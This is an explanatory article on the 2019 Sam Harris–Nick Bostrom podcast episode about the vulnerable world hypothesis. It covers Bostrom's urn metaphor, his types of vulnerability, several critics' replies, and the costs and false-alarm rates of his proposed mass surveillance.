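# Sam Harris and Nick Bostrom, "Will We Destroy the Future?": the 2019 conversation on the vulnerable world

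## What was the episode, and how far did it spread Bostrom's paper?

Sam Harris, an American neuroscientist and author, released *Will We Destroy the Future?*, episode 151 of his podcast *Making Sense*, on 18 March 2019. He and his guest, the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom, discuss existential risk, roughly the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Much of the conversation concerns "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a paper Bostrom had put online four months earlier. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this term for a world with little power to stop crimes before they happen, little global governance and a wide range of human motives.

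Harris studied philosophy at Stanford, took a doctorate in neuroscience at the University of California, Los Angeles, and became known as a critic of religion with *The End of Faith* (2004). He first called the podcast *Waking Up*, a title he now uses for a meditation app. At the time of the interview, Bostrom was a professor at Oxford and director of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that studied humanity's long-run prospects and closed in April 2024. His best-known book is *Superintelligence* (2014), whose title refers to an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in practically all fields. The book had already influenced Harris before the interview.

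He says they will discuss three papers. One is on the vulnerable world, and another presents the simulation argument, which Bostrom described on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Nick Bostrom* episode as a claim that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilizations at our stage go extinct before technological maturity, almost all mature ones lose interest in simulating their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. The third paper, "Where Are They?", argues that finding traces of life on another planet would be bad news, because it would make it more likely that whatever stops life from spreading across the galaxy still lies ahead of us. They also discuss the Doomsday Argument, which treats each of us as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live and infers from our place in the birth order that the total is probably not enormously larger than the number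 born so far. All four topics bear on how long a civilization like ours can expect to last.

### Why so few people care

Harris begins with a puzzle about attention. If the survival of the species is at stake, why do so few people think about it?

Bostrom first has to say what he means. An existential risk, on his definition, is a risk to the survival of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of permanently and drastically reducing its potential for a good future. The second half matters as much as the first. A tyranny that covered the world and never ended would count, even if nobody died in setting it up. The Black Death would not, horrible as it was, because Europe recovered. (The vulnerable world paper uses a lower bar, so a disaster can be bad enough for its hypothesis without being existential.)

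He attributes the neglect to the fact that reducing existential risk is a public good. Nobody can be kept from enjoying such a good, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else. People tend to supply too little of these goods because each contributor pays the full cost of a contribution but gets only a small part of the benefit. A country with 4 per cent of the world's population that pays for a defence against asteroids gets about 4 per cent of the benefit to people now alive, and the rest of the world rides free. With existential risk, the free riders also include every later generation, who cannot pay, vote or bargain with us. If they are counted, the country's share of the benefit is almost zero.

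That is a good account of why governments underinvest. It explains less about individuals, many of whom do give money to strangers who will never repay them. For them, Harris offers an explanation drawn from the work of the psychologist Paul Slovic. In experiments by Slovic and others, people respond most generously to a single identified child in need. Sympathy can fall when a second child is added, and donations fall when the child's photograph appears beside statistics about the scale of the problem. Harris treats this as a moral illusion, comparable to an optical one, because the feeling persists even though hardly anyone would, on reflection, defend caring less about two children than about one of them. Extinction would then be the worst case for human sympathy, because it would have billions of victims and no single person to identify with.

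Harris himself, though, makes the large step from Slovic's experiments to extinction. The experiments concern needy children who exist, while most of the people lost in an extinction would be people who never existed. Someone can decline to mourn them on principle, without falling for any illusion. They might hold that nobody is wronged by not being born. Or they might think that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, in which case an empty future looks far less terrible, provided the end is painless. Harris lists the asymmetry between happiness and suffering among the episode's topics. Slovic's findings can't settle that disagreement, but they help explain why people who would call extinction a catastrophe if asked still spend so little time on it.

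For those people Bostrom has an argument from expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. The future could contain vastly more people than the present, so even a tiny cut in the chance of losing it is worth a great deal. Bostrom had put numbers on this years before the interview, in his 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". A conservative estimate there, which leaves out settling space, puts the lives at stake at 10<sup>16</sup>, or ten million billion. Suppose some measure lowers the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10<sup>-8</sup>. Then

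10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>,

which is an expected hundred million lives.

The multiplication is simple, but its premises are harder to accept. One is that a life in the distant future counts as much as a life today. Another is that anyone could know that a given project lowers the risk by one part in a hundred million rather than raising it by the same amount. No experiment could measure a change that small. And because the first number is so large, almost any sacrifice in the present seems worth making if it improves humanity's odds even slightly. That should worry readers, because the sacrifice discussed later in the conversation is mass surveillance.

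Bostrom does not label himself a utilitarian, someone who holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, though listeners might take all this for that doctrine. He has written about what follows if utilitarianism is true, but he describes himself as uncertain between moral theories.

He proposes replacing it with a "moral parliament", an idea he sketched in 2009 with his Oxford colleague Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable one thinks the theory is. The delegates bargain and vote, and one does what the parliament decides. For example, someone might give utilitarianism a 40 per cent chance of being right, a theory of rights and duties another 40, and a view that puts family and friends first the remaining 20. The utilitarian delegates may care intensely about research into extinction risks and the others only mildly, so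 the utilitarians will probably get funding for it. In return, they will have to concede on other issues, perhaps by agreeing that one keeps promises even when breaking them would do slightly more good.

The parliament differs from a simple average of the theories because its members bargain. If one multiplied each theory's probability by the stakes it assigns, utilitarianism would win nearly every vote, even at a probability of 1 per cent, because it counts 10<sup>16</sup> lives. In the parliament, a theory's share of seats depends on its probability, however large its stakes. Bostrom can therefore keep existential risk near the top of the agenda without letting it override everything else. But the model is vague, so it works better as a picture of moral uncertainty than as a way to compute a decision. It has no agreed rules of procedure, and two people who start with different probabilities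 will seat different parliaments and may get different answers.

### Three lengths of the same conversation

The free version of the episode now runs about 33 minutes, out of a full conversation of about an hour and 43 minutes. It breaks off during the discussion of nuclear deterrence, before Harris and Bostrom reach the remedies. This matters for any claim about the episode's influence, because if the free version was always this short, people without a subscription would have heard about the danger Bostrom describes but not his remedies, which are the controversial part.

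The evidence suggests that the cut came later. The book and audio service Bookmate lists Harris's *Will We Destroy the Future?* as free, with the year 2019 and a length of 1:42:49. Its description includes an invitation to support the podcast and receive "subscriber-only content", but nothing about subscribing to hear the rest. Episode 153, released in April 2019, also seems to have been shortened later. Edge's *Possible Minds* (2019) notice gave its length as nearly four hours when it came out, but the directory My Podcast Data's *Making Sense with Sam Harris* page, which includes episodes from as late as 2025, lists it at 1:38:45. The same directory lists several 2017 episodes at around half an hour. By April 2020, several new episodes in the public feed of Harris's *Making Sense with Sam Harris* carried a message to subscribe "to continue listening", and by that August access to full episodes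 was on sale on the Making Sense home page.

Harris probably released the full episode for free at first and shortened his back catalogue after moving to subscriptions, but this isn't certain. The year on the Bookmate listing may be that of the episode rather than the listing. In the directory, an episode from July 2018 also has a line asking people to subscribe for "the rest of this episode". That line could be a later edit, or Harris could already have been holding back parts of some episodes before he spoke to Bostrom. Without the public file as it stood in March 2019, the 33-minute version is no evidence of what listeners heard that spring.

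On 20 November 2023 Harris released a third version of the conversation as part of a "best of" series. *Will We Destroy the Future?* (2023) runs an hour and 33 minutes, about ten minutes less than the original. According to Harris's site, re-released episodes "may have been edited for relevance", so a remark missing from the 2023 version may still be in the original.

### Did the episode spread the paper?

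Bostrom's working paper was already finding readers before Harris discussed it, so there is little basis for crediting him with bringing an obscure paper to a mass audience.

Bostrom posted the working paper in November 2018. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, reproduced its headings, some definitions and its conclusion, though the poster admitted to not having time to read it all. The economist Robin Hanson published a sceptical reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018), on his blog Overcoming Bias. It quotes the paper at length, so his readers saw much of the argument as well as his doubts. Kelsey Piper wrote a long article about the paper for Vox that November, and the Financial Times covered it too. So the paper had already reached a general audience when Harris released the episode in March 2019, though probably a smaller one than his.

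It is not clear that the episode caused the press interest that followed it. On 16 April 2019 the technology site The Next Web ran *Oxford philosopher's newest hypothesis predicts the rise of super villains* (2019). Despite its headline, the article quotes the working paper's own statement of the hypothesis, lists the paper's four possible ways of stabilizing the world, and notes that Bostrom is not endorsing the hypothesis as correct. It does not mention Harris. Bostrom also presented the argument at the TED conference that month, in what Oxford's page for his *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* calls "a lively session". The episode had come out only about a month earlier, so it probably did not lead to the TED talk.

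The journal *Global Policy* published the paper in September 2019. In 2021 Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe retold the argument for general readers in an essay for the magazine Aeon, "How vulnerable is the world?". Xiaohu Zhu translated the 2018 working paper into Chinese as *弱势世界假设*. People could have come across the idea through any of these versions without having heard of episode 151.

The later reuses of the episode were all by Harris. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, he discussed "turn-key totalitarianism" with the psychologist Paul Bloom. The phrase, already among the topics of the Bostrom interview, refers to surveillance machinery that a later government could switch on for oppression. Harris also included the interview in his book *Making Sense* (2020), which collects a dozen conversations from roughly two hundred podcast episodes, so he evidently thought it one of his best.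 The Publishers Weekly review of the book named the interview first among the highlights and noted that the texts carry "many small amendments and clarifications", so the printed version is a revised text rather than a transcript.

The same review describes the Bostrom chapter as a conversation about existential risk, the Cold War and nuclear deterrence. It doesn't mention the vulnerable world hypothesis or surveillance, which suggests that some readers may not take those ideas away from the chapter.

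In April 2023, the filmmaker Jay Shapiro also used the exchange about Bostrom's urn, his image for the process of invention, in a compilation for the series *The Essential Sam Harris*. Harris (2023) describes the episode as being about existential threat, with a focus on nuclear war. Near the start, Bostrom explains how technologies such as DNA synthesis could leave humanity more exposed to malicious actors. The episode then turns to the historian Fred Kaplan on a nuclear first strike, the former defence secretary William Perry on nuclear terrorism, and Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of catastrophe, before closing with the historian Yuval Noah Harari on shared myths. The compilation thus uses the urn to introduce other people's subjects, and its published description does not mention the policing and global governance that Bostrom's paper goes on to discuss.

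Nobody appears to have published audience numbers for this episode. Harris says the podcast as a whole had more than one hundred million downloads by the time of the book. That averages about half a million for each of the roughly 200 episodes then out, which gives a sense of the podcast's reach but isn't an estimate for episode 151, since downloads of a popular podcast usually vary between episodes. Downloads also don't show how many people listened to the end or went on to read the paper in *Global Policy*.

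Harris's conversations with the philosopher William MacAskill had a more visible effect. MacAskill helped found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income, and enough new members named the podcast as their reason for joining that its influence showed in the pledges. Bostrom asked listeners for no pledge, and nobody counted how many went on to read his work. Harris's frequent reuse of the Bostrom episode is evidence of its reach, but its separate effect on the paper's spread has not been measured.

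## What is the vulnerable world hypothesis, and is the urn a good picture of invention?

Bostrom asks readers to picture human creativity as drawing balls out of a giant urn. Each ball is an idea, a discovery or an invention. White balls are beneficial, and gray ones do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. Humanity has drawn many of both, and he thinks the overall effect has been overwhelmingly good. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. If someone draws one, nobody can put it back, because people can't un-invent things.

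The balls include ideologies and ways of organizing an institution as well as machines, so in principle a black ball could be a political idea. The worry is older than Bostrom's paper. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* traces an early version to the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech in the House of Lords about the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

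### The exact claim

Put simply, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's formal version adds that humanity will at some point reach the dangerous capabilities if technology keeps developing, and it makes an exception for a civilization that has sufficiently left the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

1. States have limited power to stop crimes in advance. They can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make an illegal act virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
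2. Global governance is limited. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives vary widely. Many people and governments pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

"Devastation" means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. With 8 billion people alive, that death toll would be 1.2 billion, which as a share of the population is more than double the toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by about 15 per cent or less and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because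 he wants to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic political change, and for most people a billion deaths would be.

Even if the hypothesis is true, doom is avoidable, because the world could leave the semi-anarchic condition in time. Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and says only that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. This claim is hard to deny, because anyone confident that the world is safe needs a reason that covers technologies nobody has thought of yet. But it is also weak, since it can be accepted both by someone who thinks the hypothesis is as likely to be false as true and by someone who is almost sure that it is true.

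### Easy nukes

Bostrom sorts possible vulnerabilities into four types. In a type-1 vulnerability, some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it. The episode's example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make by baking sand in a microwave oven.

The paper's version is longer and starts from real events. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Szilard was so annoyed that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. But Szilard could not have known that in 1933, and Bostrom asks the reader to imagine that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and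 a battery had been enough.

The energy alone would not have made such a bomb expensive. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a set of working notes on Bostrom's paper, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000.

In Bostrom's alternative history, Szilard can't keep the secret. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he has to tell them why, which spreads the dangerous knowledge. If he gives no reason, few of them will listen. Even if the US government bans nuclear physics, physicists will wonder what they weren't supposed to find, and some of them will find it.

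Harris asks whether the end of civilization would then be inevitable. The paper describes two outcomes, and humanity survives in both. In the one Bostrom calls optimistic, people destroy many cities and abandon others, and the survivors live without electricity or glass, under constant police raids and the threat of execution on the spot. In the pessimistic one, society breaks up into warring factions and keeps collapsing until nobody can build a bomb. Even then, the survivors would remember how to build one, and the danger would return once they relearned how to make sheet glass and generate electricity.

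How many people would actually use such a weapon? Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter. Taking exactly one in a million, a world of 8 billion people has

8,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000

of them. To reach the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, each would have to kill 150,000 people, which one bomb in a large city could do. They wouldn't need to plan anything together.

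If the weapon is harder to make, fewer of the 8,000 will manage it, and each attack has to be worse to produce the same total. The table assumes that people in the residual are as capable as everyone else and that each attacks once.

| Share of people able to use the weapon | Expected number of attackers | Deaths per attack needed for devastation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 15 million |
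| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 150 million |
| 1 in 8,000 | 1 | 1.2 billion |

Bostrom therefore treats two equally difficult projects differently. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. It would count as vulnerable if the same group could, in the same time, release a disease that kills billions.

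The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and the nuclear version depends heavily on it. If the true figure were one in a billion, there would be eight attackers, and at 150,000 deaths each they would kill 1.2 million people. That would be horrific, but it is only a thousandth of the threshold. The disease version is much less sensitive to the guess, because a single group is enough. Bostrom points out that both the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. So a few such groups are known to have existed, but there is no similar record of thousands of willing individuals.

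### Bad incentives and bad luck

In a type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both the United States and the Soviet Union could absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back, largely because missile submarines were hard to find. Neither could gain by striking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first would have come through almost unharmed, or at least would have expected to. Each government would have known this about the other, and fear alone could have started a war that neither wanted.

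The real Cold War may have come closer to this than strategists believed. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a period when the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were, in port or at sea.

Harris and Bostrom discuss deterrence and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which raise the question of how much of humanity's survival was luck. In the paper, Bostrom reports President Kennedy's view that the crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. He also cites a 2013 estimate, based on a dataset of near misses, that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. But the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the probability of nuclear war was always very low.

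The peaceful outcome of the crisis does little to settle this. Peace had a chance of between a half and two thirds if Kennedy was right, and was almost certain if Waltz and Mueller are right, so the outcome favours Waltz and Mueller's view by two to one at most. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on who is right. Even if the real Cold War was fairly safe, slightly different technology could have made it much more dangerous, and nobody chose the technology with that in mind.

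In a type-2b vulnerability, a great many weak actors each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. In Bostrom's example, which he calls "worse global warming," the climate responds so strongly to carbon dioxide that temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3. Drivers and factory owners would together destroy civilization by pursuing ordinary comfort and profit, though none of them could do it alone or would want to.

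The temptation might not have to be large. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small share of their annual income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent could tempt that many, because most people give so little to global charity, though he admits that people may give up more to avoid causing harm than to do good. But a semi-anarchic world can sometimes solve a problem of this kind, at least when the substitutes are cheap. Under the Montreal Protocol, states agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

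A type-0 vulnerability is an accident that nobody foresaw. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, realized that a nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air or the oceans. The project's scientists calculated that it would not, and the first nuclear test, in 1945, confirmed this. For the Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom calls it lucky that the scientists made their mistake in 1954 and not in 1942.

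Igniting the atmosphere could have been a type-0 or a type-2a case, depending on why the scientists took the risk. If they had found a 1 per cent chance of it and gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, Bostrom would class that as type-2a, because rivalry pushed them into the risk. He puts an unsafe race to build superintelligence in the same class. In a type-0 case, the people involved would go ahead even if they could all coordinate, because they sincerely but wrongly believe that the benefits exceed the costs.

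### Does drawing long enough guarantee a black ball?

If there is a black ball in the urn and research continues, Bostrom writes, "we will eventually reach it and pull it out". That holds if people eventually empty the urn, or if every draw carries at least some fixed risk. At a constant 10 per cent risk per century, the chance of surviving 50 centuries is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about half of 1 per cent. If the risk instead starts at 10 per cent and halves every century, the chance of surviving forever is about 81 per cent. Long-term survival therefore depends largely on whether the risk falls over time, and the urn in its simplest form gives no reason why it should.

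One reason is that some inventions make others less dangerous. A new pathogen is a much smaller threat to people who already have a vaccine. Bostrom allows for this when he writes about vulnerabilities "opening and closing". Easy nukes would stop being a vulnerability once people could affordably prevent the explosions from doing unacceptable damage. A ball's colour would then depend on which balls people had already drawn.

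He makes other changes to the metaphor himself. The balls might have textures that give clues to their colour, so people could avoid the suspicious ones. Strings might connect them, so that drawing a harmless-looking ball pulls out a dangerous one too. The urn is probably long and narrow, because some inventions have to come before others. And a crowd of prospectors is grabbing for "gold and glory, and citations", rather than one careful hand reaching in. The textures make the picture more hopeful, but the crowd makes it less so, because one cautious inventor can't stop the others.

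The economist Maxwell Tabarrok draws a more optimistic conclusion from the interaction between inventions. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he supposes that every black ball has an antidote in the urn. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball has an even chance of coming out before its antidote. If they draw several at once, the two may come out together and do no harm. More inventors working in parallel should therefore reduce the risk.

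The benefit is small unless people draw a large part of the urn at once. If 100 balls are drawn ten at a time, a black ball and its antidote come out together only one time in 11, so the risk falls from 50 per cent to about 45. Tabarrok has a better argument about speed. If a black ball takes time to do its damage, faster progress shortens the wait for the antidote. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the total risk is 18 per cent over a 20-year wait and just under 10 per cent over a ten-year wait.

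Both arguments assume that the antidotes exist and that a fully developed technology would be safe, which is much of what is in dispute. Bostrom thinks there may be no protective technology against nuclear weapons, and that attack could keep its advantage over defence however far technology advances. An antidote can also create a new problem. A missile shield protects the country that owns it, but also makes it safer for that country to strike first.

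Nielsen objects to the urn for a different reason. He argues that danger depends on the whole collection of technologies and institutions a society has at a given time, rather than on any single ball. Fire, for example, is much less of a threat to a society that has fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building regulations. This is a good criticism of the picture, but it does little to weaken the formal hypothesis, which is about a set of capabilities rather than one invention.

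Nielsen's remark that most possible technologies will never be discovered is a more serious objection. There are far too many ways to arrange matter and information for anyone to search them all, so the urn could contain a black ball that nobody ever draws. In that case the simple version of the hypothesis would be true and the formal one false. Nielsen gives the best answer himself elsewhere in the notes, where he says that people don't search at random. New weapons usually come from better understanding, which helps inventors work out where to look.

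Nielsen also calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. Roughly, it is that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its destruction near-inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic condition. He thinks many people who work on technology assume this without arguing for it. To show how wrong they could be, he imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide normally puts fires out, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Then someone learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a hot spark. The magnesium burns so fiercely that it pulls more oxygen out of the carbon dioxide, and the fire spreads across the planet. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry, but the example doesn't have to be exactly right to show that people can live with a danger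 for their whole history and have no reason to suspect it.

### Looking into the urn

The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2025), in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random, when every technology grows out of earlier ones by steps that engineers can explain. He wants researchers to map these connections, much as strategy games show players a "tech tree" of what each discovery leads to, so that people could see the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He argues that a good mechanic doesn't need to know every part of a car, only which groups of parts do what and which are likely to fail. To critics who say the map would be too complex to draw, he replies that experts have often declared things impossible shortly before someone did them.

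That reply also works against him. If experts are so bad at seeing what is possible, their map will have holes, and the black balls may be in them. The mechanic has also seen thousands of broken cars, while nobody has seen a civilization destroyed by its own invention. And a map that showed exactly where the dangerous technologies were would be very useful to anyone who wanted such a technology. Bostrom notes that even risk assessment can increase risk by spreading dangerous information, which was also Szilard's problem. A partial map could still help funders decide which lines of research to avoid, but it would have to stay partly secret.

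Ćirković also argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. People join it because of things that happen to them, and he thinks totalitarianism is an important cause. His main example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, but the general point is reasonable, and it means that the 8,000 could grow or shrink with politics.

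Bostrom estimates that halving the group would cut type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a given black ball would require. Suppose the number could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Going from 8,000 attackers to 4,000 then saves civilization only if the number required lies between those two figures, which has a probability of log<sub>10</sub>(2) ÷ 4, or about 7.5 per cent.

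### Collapse without a black ball

David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risk, rejects the assumption in all these replies that the danger comes from something recognizably destructive. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), he argues that white and gray balls could bring down civilization on their own as they accumulate. He replaces the urn with a landscape that a robot explores in search of rewards. The robot may fall into a trap, which corresponds to drawing a black ball, or it may dig so much that the ground gives way.

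The reason is that technologies come to depend on one another. If a system needs all of its N parts, and each part fails independently with probability F<sub>i</sub>, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F<sub>1</sub>)(1 − F<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − F<sub>N</sub>).

If each part of a system has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 10 per cent with ten parts and 63 per cent with a hundred. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellites, chip factories and remote servers, which thousands of other farms also rely on.

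Backups can reduce the risk of failure. Two independent systems that each fail 1 per cent of the time will fail together only once in 10,000 times. Manheim accepts that engineers can build resilience in, and gives computer networks as an example. But he doubts that companies will pay for enough of it, because a company that fails doesn't bear the losses of everyone who depended on it. Backups may also share a hidden weakness. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down.

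To get from a shortage of metallic paint to the collapse of civilization, Manheim needs critical systems that nobody can replace with simpler ones, failures rare enough that people keep building on top of the weak points, and failures that spread or strike many systems at once. He says his hypothesis would be wrong if new technology came to favour robustness in every critical field, or if engineers became good at finding weak points in advance. He makes a good case that fragility is a serious risk, but a much weaker one that collapse is inevitable. Even if he is right only about the risk, stronger policing would do nothing to reduce it, because such a collapse could happen without anyone intending harm.

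## Would worldwide surveillance be a reasonable price for safety?

A collapse of the kind Manheim describes can happen without an attacker, but Bostrom's remedies are mainly for dangers that arise because people have a reason to use a destructive technology. He considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much stronger preventive policing, and global governance that can settle the most serious disputes between states. He argues that the first two offer only limited protection, so the case depends on policing and governance.

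In his summary of the episode, Harris lists "the possible need for 'turnkey totalitarianism'" among the topics but doesn't explain it. The reasoning behind it is in the paper.

### Why the milder remedies fall short

Stopping technology altogether would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, and that succeeding would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate forever.

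Bostrom is more hopeful about "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth an easier route to a bomb. This approach can help even if people eventually invent everything that can be invented, since it is better to have the vaccine before the pathogen. Scientists sometimes say that if they don't make a discovery, somebody else will. He replies that their work is a waste of money if it has no effect on when the discovery comes, and that if it does, even a month's delay could matter. But delay doesn't solve the problem if attack keeps its advantage over defence indefinitely.

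Changing people's motives does little against weapons that anyone can use. Because nobody knows how many attackers a black ball would require, halving an apocalyptic residual of 8,000 people would cut the risk by less than a tenth. On the same assumptions, halving the risk would require shrinking the residual to about 90 people worldwide.

Motives matter more when only a few actors have the weapon. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the nuclear powers got along as well as Finland and Sweden do. Similarly, if only specialists in certain laboratories can use a new biological technology in its first years, screening job applicants could gain some time.

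The other mild remedies have similar gaps. Secrecy can't stop someone else from making the same discovery, and it can backfire. Bostrom notes that a public debate about whether to publish certain bird flu research may have drawn more attention to the results than publication would have. Restricting materials works for enriched uranium but not for glass and batteries. Deterrence fails against people who would attack even if they knew they would be caught.

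So no single mild remedy works against every black ball, but several together might still work against most. If three independent barriers each stopped nine in ten attackers, only 8 of the 8,000 would get through. Eight attackers with easy nukes would be too few to devastate civilization, but eight would be far too many if one release of a disease could kill billions. The case for extreme surveillance therefore depends mostly on weapons that would let one person or a small group devastate the world.

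### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates what such surveillance could look like with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station", who can speak to the wearer or send an inspector, the police or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until investigators need them, and software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse.

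Bostrom gave the freedom tag its Orwellian name to emphasize how sinister the device could be, but some people took it for a proposal. He said so in a later interview with Spencer Greenberg for the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, in an episode that also ran as The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*.

Bostrom says that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Whether that is right depends on how GDP is measured. In 2019, when the paper appeared in *Global Policy*, the world had about 7.7 billion people, so monitoring everyone would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion), but 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Market rates seem the better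 measure for cameras and computers, which countries buy at world prices, but the difference hardly affects the argument.

The $140 figure is a bigger uncertainty. It comes to 1.6 cents for each hour of video and audio, which has to cover the equipment, the analysis and the officers' wages. The burden would also be very uneven. In a country with an average income of $700 a year, the system would cost a fifth of national income, so richer countries would probably have to pay for it.

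Bostrom thinks the surveillance system might save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes. It might, but the savings depend on how often the system is wrong.

### How many innocent people would it flag?

Here is an illustrative calculation, in which the error rate is an assumption rather than an estimate from the paper. Suppose there are 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people, and the system flags all of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of everyone else:

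8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 innocent people,

or 100 for each plotter. A system that is right about 99.99 per cent of innocent people would still be wrong about 99 per cent of the people it flags.

This happens to match a ratio in the paper. Bostrom expects that, after easy nukes had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if that would prevent another attack. That is plausible for frightened people, but much less so for people who have not yet been attacked, and the system would have to start working before any attack if the first one could kill billions.

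The calculation also treats the search as a single test, but the tag would run all the time. If the 0.01 per cent were a daily rate and the errors fell at random, the system would flag about 3.6 per cent of innocent people, or nearly 290 million, at least once a year. Most of these cases might end with an officer asking a question and hearing a harmless answer, but officers who hear harmless answers all day may become careless about the dangerous ones.

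The designers also couldn't solve the problem of false alarms by making the system less sensitive, because it would usually then miss more real plotters. If one successful attack is enough for devastation and all 8,000 plotters try, the system has to catch about 99.99 per cent of them just to give civilization an even chance of avoiding it.

In a note, Bostrom suggests a milder version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would have to wear the tag. At his price, tagging the 808,000 people in the example would cost only about $113 million a year, and none of them would have to go to prison. But drawing up the list with an error rate of 0.01 per cent would take detailed information about everybody, which the milder version is supposed to avoid collecting.

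### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom says that if governments wait until a black ball appears, there may not be time to respond. A laboratory might publish a paper, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. Governments could then have days or even hours to act, while a system like the Panopticon would take years to build.

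International agreements are slow too. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and they could have reduced it greatly by getting rid of most of their weapons. Bostrom estimates that this would also have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but they disarmed only partly. A more frightening technology might produce more cooperation, but he calls this "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization."

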